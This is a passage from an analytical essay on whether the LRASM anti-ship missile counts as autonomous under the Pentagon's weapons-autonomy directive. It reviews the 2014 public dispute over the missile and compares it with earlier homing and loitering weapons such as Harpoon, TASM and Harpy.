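A new record-keeping rule may matter more to outsiders, because the records would be good evidence of what the Pentagon thinks an LRASM crew can order. The department's purchasing rules must now require officials to record, before development and again before fielding, why a weapon does not need senior approval. Scharre writes that the purchasing process had not previously required anyone to ask whether a weapon needed that approval. LRASM 1.1 entered service ten months after the directive was reissued, and the C-3 was due later, so the department may hold such records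 for both.

### Which orders LRASM accepts

The public record does not show which of the four orders LRASM accepts. Lockheed Martin's phrase "pre-determined targets" could mean a single ship, a class of ship within a group or a whole flotilla. The company also refers to specific targets within groups of ships, which suggests one of the narrower orders, but this is a company's summary, not a launch procedure.

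The Pentagon's label does not settle how much choice the missile has either. If the label is correct under the 2023 text, LRASM has no mode intended for attacking any enemy warship in an area. Three possible orders remain, and they give the missile very different amounts of choice. In the flotilla example, the number of ships it could attack is one, two or six, depending on the order. Using the label to rule out the area order also assumes that the Pentagon classified the missile correctly, which its critics dispute.

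### The update ordered in 2026

The original directive was due to expire in November 2022 unless the department renewed it. A May 2017 revision, included in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), removed the expiry date and otherwise updated titles and references. The 2012 definitions therefore still applied when LRASM entered service in 2018.

The 2023 text may already be out of date. In June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the secretary of war 90 days to update the directive and called for a review every year after that. *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (Associated Press, 2026) described the 2023 version as current at the time. In late July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still argued that the definitions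 needed an update, which suggests that no new ones had appeared. The deadline fell in early September, and as of December 2026 it is unclear whether the department met it.

The order calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but the passage on the update specifies no change to the definitions. For LRASM, the key wording in a new version would be the definition of a specific target group. If the department widened that definition to include a class of ship within a marked area, a missile sent to attack any enemy warship it found there could be classified as semi-autonomous, and exempt from senior review, without any change to its software.

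## The 2014 dispute over whether the missile chose its target

In December 2013 Mark Gubrud, the physicist who had criticised the directive within a week of its release, asked DARPA officials whether LRASM was an autonomous weapon system. If it was, three senior officials would have had to review it. Gubrud (2015) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the DARPA officials did not answer.

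The DARPA staff's silence proves little, because Gubrud had approached them at a robotics contest the agency was running outside Miami, and they may have known nothing about missiles. But he had good reason to ask, since DARPA had announced the first flight of what it called an "autonomous" missile in September, and Lockheed Martin (2013) used the same word in November when it announced the second flight.

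### The talks in Geneva

The argument reached a wide audience in November 2014, while diplomats met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This United Nations treaty bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The treaty's members had begun to discuss "lethal autonomous weapons systems" earlier that year. Gubrud writes that the chair of those first talks coined the phrase, and that it still had no official definition in April 2015.

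The United States had presented Directive 3000.09 at the first talks as an example for other countries, so its definitions might matter outside the Pentagon. A treaty that banned autonomous weapons but used the American definitions would not cover LRASM or any other weapon that the Pentagon called semi-autonomous. Etopia News (2015), a personal blog, raised this worry about LRASM and about a combat drone then planned for aircraft carriers. In an e-mail that the blog published, Gubrud wrote that an arms race in autonomous weapons had already begun and consisted "almost entirely" of weapons that fit the directive's definition of semi-autonomous.

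Paul Scharre, who had led the working group that drafted the directive, was by then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The CNAS briefing on the talks, *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* (Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler, 2014), pointed out that many countries already used human-supervised automatic defences against incoming rockets and missiles. It also noted that activists had proposed a principle of "meaningful human control".

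At the treaty's annual meeting, 118 countries agreed by consensus on 14 November to continue the discussion the following April, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Missile Systems and Human Control*. They did not negotiate limits on any weapon at the meeting. The Campaign, a coalition of organisations that wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, had given the delegates copies of a newspaper article about LRASM published two days before the decision. The Campaign does not claim that the article changed the outcome.

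Campaigners also studied a promotional video from Lockheed Martin. In the video, as Gubrud describes it, the missile steers around unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, picks out one ship among several and plans an approach to defeat the ship's defences, all without contact with a human decision maker. The video shows that the company was advertising the behaviour that worried the critics, though it is poor evidence of what the missile can do.

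### What the New York Times reported

The article that the Campaign handed out, *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* by the science writer John Markoff, had appeared on the front page of the New York Times on 12 November. It began with a missile test off the coast of Southern California the previous year. According to Markoff (2014), pilots aboard a B-1 bomber directed the missile at first, but halfway to its destination it cut off communication with them. Then, "without human oversight", it "decided which of three ships to attack" and hit a 260-foot unmanned freighter.

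Markoff also described Norwegian, Israeli and British missiles as part of a trend towards autonomous warfare among advanced militaries. The people he quoted included two members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists who want restrictions on military robots. One was Gubrud, who called LRASM "pretty sophisticated stuff" and described it as artificial intelligence outside human control.

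The other was Peter Asaro, the group's co-founder and vice chairman. He was more careful than Gubrud, who had already reached a verdict on LRASM, and asked for the information needed to reach one. In a passage reproduced on *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill*, a page from the Stanford law centre CIS, he said the group was concerned about how the targets are determined and, above all, who determines them. He asked whether people designate the targets or whether the systems are "automatically deciding what is a target".

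Gubrud writes that Markoff also obtained confirmation that the Pentagon classifies the missile as semi-autonomous, an answer Gubrud had failed to get a year earlier. The Campaign reports the same label. Neither gives the Pentagon's reasons, and Gubrud complained that it remained unclear what the missile would have to do to count as fully autonomous. One answer suggested by the directive is that it would have to accept an order to attack any enemy warship in an area. But outsiders could not tell from the label alone whether LRASM could do that.

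### Which flight the article describes

Two LRASM prototypes had flown against ships in 2013. DARPA's *LRASM Prototype Scores 2nd Successful Flight Test* (2013) gives the dates as 27 August and 12 November. Markoff wrote of a "bright fall day", which fits only the November flight, but some of his other details better match published accounts of the August flight.

| Detail in Markoff's account | 27 August 2013 | 12 November 2013 |
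|---|---|---|
| An autumn day | No | Yes |
| The bomber's crew directed the missile at first | The missile followed a stored route | The bomber sent targeting updates |
| The missile took over halfway | Yes | It took over, but no account gives the point |
| Three ships | Yes, according to Defense Media Network | No account gives the number |
| A 260-foot unmanned target | Yes | Yes |

Markoff may have combined the two flights. Or the testers may have repeated the August arrangement in November, with three ships and a change to autonomous guidance at the halfway point, and the short announcements may have left this out. DARPA's statement that the November test "reinforced the results" of the first would fit a repeat.

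The best account of the three ships is Defense Media Network's report on the August flight. It explains how the testers set up the range and quotes Arthur Mabbett, DARPA's programme manager, whereas StrategyPage reported three ships without giving a source. Three unmanned vessels, each 260 feet long, were moving around the test area. The testers had stacked cargo containers on them to make them look like escort warships and fitted them with transmitters that imitated enemy radars. The missile detected all three by their transmissions, identified the one it was supposed to hit, locked on with its infrared seeker and struck within several feet of the programmed point.

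The containers may explain why Markoff called the target a freighter. Readers could conclude from that word that the missile had picked out a merchant ship, but the testers had disguised the vessel as a warship.

### Whether the missile "decided"

Mabbett said that the missile detected all the targets and engaged only the one "we had told it to". If he was right, the testers chose which ship to attack, and the missile identified that ship among the three vessels. In his sentence, Markoff attributed both tasks to the missile.

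Mabbett had an interest in presenting the test as a success, but he was not responding to Markoff. He spoke about a year before the Times article came out, since Defense Media Network's article covers a launch on 17 September 2013 and describes two further flights as planned for later that year. His remark is the most direct answer available to Asaro's question, at least for the August flight, but neither the Campaign nor Gubrud mentions it. Markoff may instead have been describing the November flight, for which there is less evidence. Lockheed Martin reported that the missile identified the target with its onboard sensors, verified it and hit it "as planned", but did not report what the testers had told it to look for.

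Mabbett's account also strengthens the evidence that LRASM can tell ships apart. If it is accurate, at least one firing included ships that the missile was supposed to leave alone, which DARPA's press release does not mention. The evidence is still modest, because a missile that picked one of the three ships at random would have hit the right one a third of the time. The ships were the same length, and Defense Media Network does not explain how their transmitters or containers differed, so it is hard to judge how difficult the task was. The missile may have relied partly on where it expected the target to be. The test included no merchant ships, and there is no sign that anyone jammed the missile or that its cue was old.

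Mabbett also does not explain what "told" involved. His team might have loaded a description that fitted only one vessel, or a type of radar that only one of the three happened to carry. Either instruction would have had the same result in this test, but in a war the second could lead the missile to any ship with that radar. Mabbett said too that the missile could engage "targets of interest" without much advance knowledge, and a crew that knows less in advance is likely to load a description that fits more ships.

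Markoff's statement that the missile "severed communication" with its operators is harder to support. DARPA and Lockheed Martin wrote that the missile switched to autonomous guidance, meaning it began to steer by its own sensors. It could do that with its radio still working, and neither organisation reported that the link was cut. The phrase "without human oversight" is also doubtful for the August flight, because a Navy fighter followed the missile. The fighter's crew could see what the missile was doing, though DARPA does not mention whether anyone could have stopped it.

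The headline's "Whom to Kill" does not fit the test, since there was nobody on the ships and the warhead was inert. Markoff did report that the target was unmanned, and the headline is about a fear of what such weapons might do. It describes war more accurately, because warships have crews, and a missile that chooses which of three ships to hit also determines which crew is in danger. But LRASM looks for ships, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it can recognise people.

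### The replies

Horowitz and Scharre responded in the magazine Politico on 19 November. Scharre and Horowitz (2014), in *Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, wrote that homing munitions have some autonomy, have existed since the Second World War and are used by nearly every modern military, and asked whether these, too, were "killer robots". In a note for a defence website the same day, Horowitz and Scharre (2014), in *Are “precision-guided munitions” really “killer robots”?*, described their subject as the difference between killer robots and present and future smart weapons. They added that Politico's headline was more sensational than the article because authors don't choose their headlines; the same may be true of Markoff's headline.

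Their comparison with torpedoes raises a problem for the critics. If LRASM is a killer robot because it finds its target after launch, then so is a homing torpedo from the 1940s, and a ban would cover weapons that navies have used for generations. The comparison is less useful for deciding how much choice LRASM has. Unlike a torpedo that follows propeller noise, LRASM compares several ships with a stored description and rejects those that don't match. This may make it less likely to hit the wrong ship, but it also means that more depends on its software.

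The Campaign published its own reply on 24 November, setting out the competing views of LRASM and similar missiles. CNAS regarded them as precision-guided weapons under human control, because "a person selects the targets they are engaging". Human Rights Watch and others called them "precursors" to fully autonomous weapons, which implies that they were not yet fully autonomous. The Campaign did not choose between these views or call LRASM a killer robot.

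The Campaign addressed the charge that activists were "shifting the goalposts" by going after existing weapons. It said that it wanted a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, but that its members could still question how existing weapons choose targets and use force. Noel Sharkey, who chaired the scientists' committee to which Asaro and Gubrud belonged, called for objective scientific study of systems "on the cusp of autonomy" to determine whether people had enough control over them. The Campaign also asked governments to be more open about how these missiles work.

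That position was defensible for people who had only press releases and a promotional video to go on. But if campaigners treated fully autonomous weapons as something still to come, governments could keep improving missiles such as LRASM without conceding that a ban should apply to them. Gubrud made this objection in his e-mail to Etopia News. He predicted that if campaigners kept pretending that existing weapons were not the ones they feared, everyone would eventually conclude that it was too late to stop the arms race.

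He also attacked people's motives, writing that Scharre and Horowitz did not want any effective arms control and that some opponents of killer robots were "afraid to engage the complexities of the issue". He offered no evidence for either charge in the e-mail, and the argument about where to draw the line does not depend on them.

Gubrud replied to Horowitz and Scharre on 4 December 2014 in *Killer Robots and Laser-Guided Bombs*. By the next spring, the two sides were arguing about the definition. Gubrud reports that after several exchanges with him, Scharre and Horowitz proposed defining semi-autonomous weapons as those intended to engage only targets that "a human has decided are to be engaged". They preferred not to use the word "decision" for anything a weapon does. By that usage, Markoff's sentence would be wrong regardless of how the missile had picked its ship. Gubrud replied that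 machines do make decisions in the ordinary engineering sense, and that the new definition clarified very little.

### From "autonomous" to "semi-autonomous"

The official vocabulary also changed. Earlier programme descriptions said the missile used "autonomous guidance algorithms", and the 2013 announcements also called it autonomous. NAVAIR's current page has the same sentence about using imprecise cues to find specific targets, but now calls the algorithms "semi-autonomous". DARPA's later programme summary also uses that word.

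It is uncertain when the agencies edited these pages. The Pentagon's label was public by November 2014, a year after Lockheed Martin's announcement, but the pages could have changed before or after that. A programme description from February 2015 doesn't narrow the range. Its sentence about the aim of depending less on surveillance aircraft, network links and GPS contains neither "autonomous" nor "semi-autonomous" (DARPA, 2015), but neither did the matching sentence in DARPA's 2013 release, where "autonomous" appeared in the sentence before.

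The reason for the change is also unknown. Officials may have wanted the descriptions to match the directive, though DARPA kept using "autonomous" for at least nine months after the directive gave the word an official meaning. They may have been reacting to criticism, since Gubrud had asked his question in December 2013 and Markoff asked much the same one in 2014. Or the design may have changed when LRASM became a Navy programme in February 2014. No public statement from DARPA, the Navy or Lockheed Martin supports any of these explanations over the others.

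Lockheed Martin's 2013 announcement is some evidence against a change of design. In it, the company called the missile autonomous and wrote that LRASM would destroy "specific targets within a group of ships". It made almost the same claim in 2018, when the Pentagon labelled the missile semi-autonomous. Like DARPA, the company may have used "autonomous" in 2013 only in the engineers' sense.

By March 2015 Lockheed Martin was no longer volunteering the word "autonomous" to describe LRASM. Etopia News asked whether the company considered the missile autonomous and reported that it had so far declined to respond. A large manufacturer might ignore a small blog for many reasons, but the question had become harder to answer than it was in 2013. Saying yes would have contradicted the Pentagon's classification, while the company's own press release ruled out saying no.

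## How other searching weapons compare

In 2014, Horowitz and Scharre defended missiles such as LRASM by comparing them with homing torpedoes of the Second World War. Their critics could have pointed to Harpy, an Israeli weapon that flies over an area for hours and dives on an enemy radar when it detects one. American authors, including Horowitz and Scharre, classify Harpy as autonomous. The torpedoes, Harpy and LRASM all find their targets after launch, so this ability can't distinguish semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones.

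### Wren and Harpoon

The German Wren torpedo homed on the noise of a ship's propeller. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes how crews used it. A U-boat found an enemy ship and fired the Wren at it. The torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise. The crew could not call it back.

The Wren had almost no ability to recognise its target. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, two U-boats sank in the winter of 1943–44 when their own torpedoes circled back and homed on them. Crews learned to dive and go silent after firing. Scharre and Horowitz still count the Wren as a weapon with a human "in the loop", because the crew knew which ship it was attacking and used the torpedo much like an unguided one that could correct its aim. Its classification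 therefore depends on how crews used it, not on the quality of its sensors.

Harpoon crews also fire at a ship that somebody has already found. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the missile began with a range of only 30 miles. If the missile flies at 500 knots and the ship moves at 30 knots, as assumed earlier, a shot of 30 nautical miles leaves an area of uncertainty of about 10 square nautical miles. A shot of 60 nautical miles takes about seven minutes and leaves an area of about 41 square nautical miles.

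The crew can reduce the risk to other ships by having the seeker turn on later. *Army of None* describes a mode in which Harpoon flies a zigzag course on inertial navigation and turns on its radar only at a set location, so that it passes other ships without attacking them. Lipton (2023), reporting Scharre's views in the New York Times, writes that homing weapons generally cannot be recalled and that Harpoon has "limited autonomy". The usual American label is still "semi-autonomous", which ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* applies to "fire-and-forget" weapons, which need no guidance from the crew after launch.

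### Harpy and LOCAAS

Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies a search pattern over an area until it finds a target of a given type. Its crew may suspect that an area contains enemy radars without knowing where they are. Boulanin and Verbruggen explain that the weapon flies to a preset area, switches on a seeker that detects radar transmissions, and may use stored rules to choose among the radars it finds. No person approves the target it selects. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an American policy group, lists Harpy-class weapons among fielded systems that can select and engage targets without a human pulling the trigger on each shot.

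Scharre and Horowitz compare Harpy with HARM, an American missile that also attacks radars. HARM has a range of about 90 km and a top speed of over 1,200 km an hour, so it flies for roughly four and a half minutes. Harpy can cover 500 km at no more than 185 km an hour, which takes at least 2.7 hours, about 36 times as long. A crew that fired HARM without knowing of a particular radar would almost certainly waste it, whereas Harpy has time to find one. Since both weapons hunt the same kind of target, the main difference between them is the freedom to search.

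Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the Harpy NG, a later version of the Harpy, can loiter for nine hours and has a mode in which an operator can abort an attack until a few seconds before impact. It can therefore search for much longer than the original and still leave a person in control of the attack, as long as the radio link works.

The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was an American cruise missile that the Pentagon tested but never fielded. Work writes that its developers wanted it to find mobile missile launchers that fired and then hid, while Scharre and Horowitz say its targets were tanks. It could fly out as far as 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its target library. Work calls this a "bounded search" weapon, meaning that people limit where and for how long it searches but do not choose the particular target.

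According to Work, Pentagon leaders did not field LOCAAS because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search area or the length of the mission grew. As with LRASM, a larger area contains more objects that the software might wrongly accept as targets. When the search area was close, LOCAAS arrived with more fuel and could search more ground, which could increase the risk.

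Vehicles can also move during the search. A commander might check before launch that a box contains no buses, but a bus can drive into it while the missile is still searching. A datalink would have let a person check again, but Work notes that it would have made the weapon more expensive and introduced new vulnerabilities. Fear of unintended attacks was probably a major reason for cancelling LOCAAS, but not the only one. Boulanin and Verbruggen also mention technical problems and cost among the reasons for cancelling it and similar programmes, and report that the US Air Force was reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times.

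### The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile

The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM) is the hardest to classify. The US Navy had it in service from 1982 to 1994, according to *Army of None*, and never fired it in combat. It had a seeker derived from Harpoon's but flew much farther than Harpoon, well beyond the range at which the launching ship or submarine could detect a target.

Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2*, a post on a naval history blog that draws on a book by Norman Friedman, explains how crews aimed the anti-ship Tomahawk. The Navy combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and radio direction-finders to track ships across the ocean, and estimated how far each had moved since the last report. The crew then planned a flight that gave the missile the best chance of detecting the target without also detecting merchant ships. The information was usually less than an hour old when it reached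 the crew, compared with several hours in the early 1970s.

According to Work, the crew fired TASM along a bearing toward an enemy ship, with an estimated range. If the missile had not detected a target by the end of that run, it flew a radar search pattern over the ship's area of uncertainty, the same task that LRASM faces.

Published accounts differ on whether crews always had a particular ship in mind when they launched TASM. *Army of None* describes crews launching it at "possible locations" of Soviet ships, which sounds more like Harpy. But *Tomahawk*, apparently a reprinted Navy training manual, describes a flight in the "general direction of an enemy ship". *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, an entry in an online missile directory, also refers to a target with an expected position.

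Bryan McGrath, a retired Navy officer who trained on TASM in the 1980s, told Scharre for *Army of None* that another sensor, such as one on a helicopter or patrol aircraft, had to detect an enemy ship before the missile was fired. He would not have wanted to fire without good evidence of a target in the area, because the missiles were expensive and he had few of them. Crews probably had a particular ship or group of ships in mind in most cases, even if the missile could have searched without one.

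American authors nevertheless group TASM with Harpy. Work lists TASM as an autonomous, bounded search weapon. Scharre and Horowitz call it a loitering munition, and *Army of None* describes it as the first operational fully autonomous weapon.

That is hard to reconcile with a test that Work proposes in the same paper. He writes that a person chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects the target after a person activates it. He describes a TASM crew as choosing an enemy ship and then firing at it, which would make the missile semi-autonomous.

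Work could reply that the crew's choice had too little effect on what the missile hit. A 1980s simulation reported by Naval Gazing provides some evidence for this. Of 139 missiles, 17 hit the intended target, 53 hit other enemy ships, 8 hit neutral ships and the remaining 61 apparently hit nothing. Among the missiles that hit a ship, 78 per cent hit one other than the intended target. The blog does not describe the scenario, so this is weak evidence of how TASM would have performed elsewhere, for instance against a lone ship in empty sea.

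According to the same post, the Navy wanted 90 per cent of the missiles to hit the original target. That goal makes sense only if the Navy meant TASM to attack a ship that a person had chosen. The Pentagon's later directive defines semi-autonomous weapons by what they are intended to engage, so a literal reading would make TASM semi-autonomous, whatever it hit in the simulation. Anyone who classes TASM as autonomous has to consider what the missile was likely to do as well as what the Navy intended.

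The table uses the same assumed speeds as before. TASM's search time is an estimate from figures in Naval Gazing. The missile could fly about 450 nautical miles, but having to fly a search pattern cut its effective range to about 250. Flying the other 200 miles would have taken 24 minutes.

| Weapon | What the crew knows at launch | Search area | Search time | What the seeker responds to | Recall | Usual US label |
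|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wren | A ship the U-boat has found | No figure | No figure | Propeller noise | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Harpoon | A reported ship's position | About 41 square nautical miles for a 60-mile shot | Part of a seven-minute flight | A ship's radar echo | Generally no | Semi-autonomous |
| TASM | A ship's bearing and estimated range | About 710 square nautical miles for a 250-mile shot with a fresh report | Up to about 24 minutes | Radar echoes and enemy radar signals | No link for updates | Autonomous |
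| LOCAAS | An area that may contain targets | 62 square miles (about 47 square nautical miles) | No figure | A match with its target library | No datalink | Autonomous |
| Harpy | An area that may contain radars | Wide, but no figure | Most of a flight of at least 2.7 hours | Radar transmissions | No | Autonomous |

### Search area

If a large search area made a weapon autonomous, LRASM would count as autonomous along with TASM. The two missiles face the same area of uncertainty if they fly at the same speed and are fired from the same distance on equally old reports. That area is about 6,360 square nautical miles for a 250-mile shot based on a report that was an hour old at launch. The C-3 version of LRASM is meant to fly further than TASM's effective range, so it could face an even larger area.

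The size of LOCAAS's search box shows that area is a poor dividing line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The box was only slightly larger than the area of uncertainty for a 60-mile Harpoon shot, and about a tenth of the 450 square nautical miles in the example of LRASM with a fresh cue. Yet LOCAAS is the only one of the three not labeled semi-autonomous.

The number of things in the area that the weapon might attack by mistake matters more. A few dozen square miles of land can contain hundreds of vehicles, while the same area of open sea may be empty. Work's extreme example is CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine that released a homing torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. It could attack without a further human decision, but he rates the risk of an unintended attack as extremely low. The mine ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly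 submarine crews knew which areas to avoid.

### Search time

Time is a better candidate because it clearly separates HARM from Harpy. TASM falls between them. Its estimated 24 minutes of searching is several times as long as HARM's whole flight but far shorter than Harpy's.

Nobody has published how long LRASM can search. Its search is closer to Harpoon's if it arrives with fuel for only one pass, and closer to TASM's if it has enough for a long search pattern.

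The estimate for TASM gives a rough idea of what a search requires. To cover 710 square miles in 200 miles of flying, a missile's seeker has to scan a strip about 3.5 miles wide, even if its passes never overlap and the ship stops moving. If the report is an hour old, the area is 6,360 square miles and the strip has to be about 32 miles wide. An LRASM with less fuel in reserve would need either a seeker with a wider view or a newer report.

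A missile that can tell ships apart could use a longer search to compare several before attacking, so a longer search is not always bad for human control. Search time therefore matters less when a weapon recognizes targets well.

### Recognition

TASM's critics in the Navy complained mostly about its poor target recognition. McGrath told Scharre that the missile could not reliably distinguish enemy ships from merchant vessels in its path, and called it "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". Commanders might have accepted the risk in an all-out war with the Soviet Union, but he thought they were unlikely to approve a shot in anything less.

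LRASM's designers set out to solve this problem, but TASM already had some means of identifying its target. According to Naval Gazing, it had a receiver set to detect radar signals characteristic of the desired target. The blog also mentions reports that the receiver could recognise only a radar carried by the two ships of the Soviet Moskva class. If those reports are right, the receiver would have been no help against most targets. LRASM probably recognises ships much better than TASM did, but the idea of a missile that searches for a particular kind of ship is old.

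It is unclear whether better recognition should affect the label. Scharre argues in *Army of None* that "freedom, not intelligence" makes a weapon autonomous. On that view, a TASM with better recognition would still be autonomous, and so would LRASM if it can search as widely and for as long. But Scharre and Horowitz also write that a weapon remains semi-autonomous if it uses target recognition to ensure it engages only what a person has decided to attack. Recognition could then be the reason to classify LRASM differently from TASM.

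The second view fits LRASM better. When a missile has to pass other ships to reach its target, the crew's choice has an effect only if the missile can tell the ships apart. But the classification then depends on how often LRASM identifies the right ship, and its error rates aren't public. TASM's owners also intended it to hit the chosen ship. If LRASM did no better than TASM in the simulation, there would be little reason to label the two missiles differently.

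Unlike TASM, LRASM also has a datalink that lets crews send it updates in flight. McGrath told Scharre that a datalink was the feature he would most want in a future missile, ahead of autonomy, because it would make him more confident about firing. A late update could make an LRASM attack resemble a Harpoon shot, but LRASM loses this advantage over TASM if an enemy jams the link.

### Properties that separate the clear cases

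Four properties separate Wren and Harpoon from LOCAAS and Harpy, and the Navy could in principle measure each of them for LRASM. The ability to recall the weapon is not one of the four, because nobody could recall a Wren, while an operator can abort some attacks by the newer Harpy.

- How old or vague can a report be before the weapon is no longer worth firing? Wren and Harpoon crews need a recent position for a ship, while a Harpy crew needs no report of any particular radar. LRASM's crew starts with a cue, but the Navy has not published how old it may be.
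- How long can the weapon search with its seeker on? Harpoon's whole flight takes minutes, and Harpy's takes hours. There is no published figure for LRASM.
- How many objects in the search area might the weapon attack? A Harpoon crew tries to keep the number to one. LOCAAS and Harpy crews accept any number, provided that they are of the right kind. In the earlier examples for busy waters, LRASM had between about one and 113 other ships in its search area, but how many of them its software might accept is unknown.
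- What share of the weapon's hits are on the target its crew chose? For Wren and Harpoon, testers could calculate this. For LOCAAS and Harpy they could not, because the crew chooses no particular target. For TASM it was 22 per cent in the one reported simulation. LRASM's crew does choose a target, but no share has been published, and the only reported firing with other ships nearby is the 2013 flight in which the missile hit the right one of three.

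## Does the human or the missile select the target?

A crew orders an LRASM attack on a ship or a group of ships, and the missile later compares the ships it finds with a stored description and attacks a match. Commentators largely agree that it works this way but disagree about which of these steps counts as selecting the target.

### The crew's decision as the dividing line

In their February 2015 paper, Scharre and Horowitz defend the semi-autonomous label for homing weapons. Their argument has three premises:

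- A weapon is autonomous if it selects and attacks targets that no person has decided to attack.
- A homing weapon attacks a target that a person has decided to attack. Its seeker helps to carry out that decision, even if it first detects the target after launch.
- Militaries have used homing weapons for more than seventy years, so a definition of autonomous weapons that includes them misses what is new about future weapons.

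They conclude that better target recognition does not make a weapon autonomous if its purpose is to hit what a person chose. A missile can become much more complex, or choose its own route, without selecting its own target. They suggest that "human-targeted" and "self-targeted" might be clearer terms than "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous". By their reasoning, LRASM is human-targeted.

Scharre and Horowitz's definitions also fix a flaw in the Pentagon's, under which one missile could count as both semi-autonomous and autonomous. They define both kinds of weapon by intended use, so a missile meant only for ships a human has chosen can't also be autonomous. But the label then depends entirely on the Navy's intentions, which outsiders can't inspect. Tan writes that militaries already field some weapons that could operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous.

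The premise about homing weapons fits LRASM less well than it fits older missiles. A crew firing an older missile can keep other ships out of the seeker's narrow view, but LRASM may have to find its target among dozens of ships. Scharre and Horowitz allow for this, expecting that future weapons may identify a particular ship by its unique signature. But LRASM then carries out the crew's decision only as reliably as its software identifies that ship.

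Scharre and Horowitz's point about seventy years of homing weapons is a good reason to reject a definition that includes every homing torpedo, but it also doesn't show whether LRASM is semi-autonomous or autonomous. LRASM was still a prototype in February 2015, so a definition could have included it without including any weapon then in service. Scharre and Horowitz also accept a few exceptions, since they classify Harpy and TASM as autonomous.

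Horowitz (2016) argues in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* that the label "autonomous" matters less for missiles than for armed drones or software that plans whole operations. In his view, even a missile programmed to attack a class of target, such as landing craft, in a set area raises ethical issues similar to those of existing weapons, because a person still decides to fire it. He makes an exception for future cruise missiles that might loiter for days and travel around the world looking for particular ships. LRASM is much closer to the landing-craft example. If Horowitz is right, classifying it as autonomous would change little ethically, though the Pentagon's rules would still require senior review.

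### Who stays responsible after launch

Work's test is whether a person chose the target before activating the weapon. An LRASM is therefore semi-autonomous if the crew names a ship before launch.

Work nevertheless uses the word "select" for both the crew and the weapon. He describes a typical semi-autonomous weapon as one that flies to the area, detects the targets there and "classifies and selects" one of them by itself. He writes that American forces long ago gave weapons their "proxy" to do this at the end of an attack. The 2023 directive uses similar wording. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions "capable of automated target selection" (reproduced in Scharre, 2023). Work therefore holds that the crew and the missile both select, and that whether the weapon is called semi-autonomous depends on whether the crew did so first.

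Work also argues that the person who orders an attack remains responsible for it and can't transfer that responsibility to a machine. Only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill, but once a person has deliberately ordered a lawful attack, the weapon may complete it without supervision, within set limits of time and space.

For LRASM, Work's most demanding requirement is that anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon have enough information about its expected performance, the target and the surroundings, including any noncombatants. A crew with a recent cue and an empty stretch of ocean could probably meet that standard. With an hour-old cue near a shipping lane, the crew would also need to know how often the software accepts the wrong ship in those conditions, which no published test has measured. Work adds that people must take responsibility for any significant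 uncertainty in how a weapon will behave, so a crew could not blame an old cue for hitting the wrong ship.

However, responsibility for a strike does not show who selected the target. Work applies the same principles to autonomous weapons, so a Harpy crew is responsible for destroying a radar that it never chose. Horowitz took a similar position in his ChinaTalk interview in early 2026, saying that American law and policy require human responsibility whether the weapon is a bow and arrow, a radar-guided missile or an autonomous weapon. He also acknowledged that a crew has little control after firing a missile that homes on radar, since nobody supervises the missile and the radar it finds might be on top of a school.

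The person responsible for a strike may also never be held accountable in practice. In his 2016 essay, Horowitz notes that an American Patriot battery malfunctioned and shot down allied aircraft in 2003, and nobody was held personally accountable. He asks whether autonomous weapons should meet a higher standard than other weapons. His example also gives critics a reason to doubt that anyone would be held accountable if an LRASM sank a ferry.

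### Matching as a lethal decision

Gubrud (2015) starts from what the missile does near the target. His argument has four premises:

- The missile has only an uncertain picture of a ship, because its sensor readings vary with the viewing angle and can suffer from bad weather or enemy countermeasures.
- Its software turns that picture into a score and attacks if the score passes a threshold. The threshold can't require certainty, or the missile would never hit anything.
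- Acting on an uncertain match is a lethal decision.
- A weapon that needs no further human action to complete an attack is autonomous.

On this view, LRASM is autonomous even when it hits the right ship. Gubrud writes that a weapon working as intended "hasn't malfunctioned (yet)".

Gubrud compares the missile to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows and take them for real things. A crew can choose a particular destroyer, but the missile can aim only at an image, and if the link is down, only the software can judge whether the image shows that destroyer. The software still makes this judgement even if, as Scharre and Horowitz prefer, we don't call it a decision. The more ships there are nearby, the more judgement is required. Gubrud's argument is therefore strongest when the link is down and many ships are nearby, which are the conditions LRASM's designers had in mind.

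He also argues against treating a weapon as semi-autonomous just because a person names the target. By that test, he writes, even the killer robot in the film *The Terminator* might count as semi-autonomous if a human gave it its orders. Scharre and Horowitz could accept that label and regulate such a robot on other grounds, but the example shows that the label does not limit how freely a machine may act in carrying out its orders.

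The obvious objection to Gubrud's definition is that it is too broad, since neither a Harpoon nor a missile that flies to fixed coordinates needs further human action after launch. Scharre and Horowitz similarly criticize the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, to which Gubrud belonged. They say that its proposed standards, if applied strictly, would ban types of weapons that date back to the catapult.

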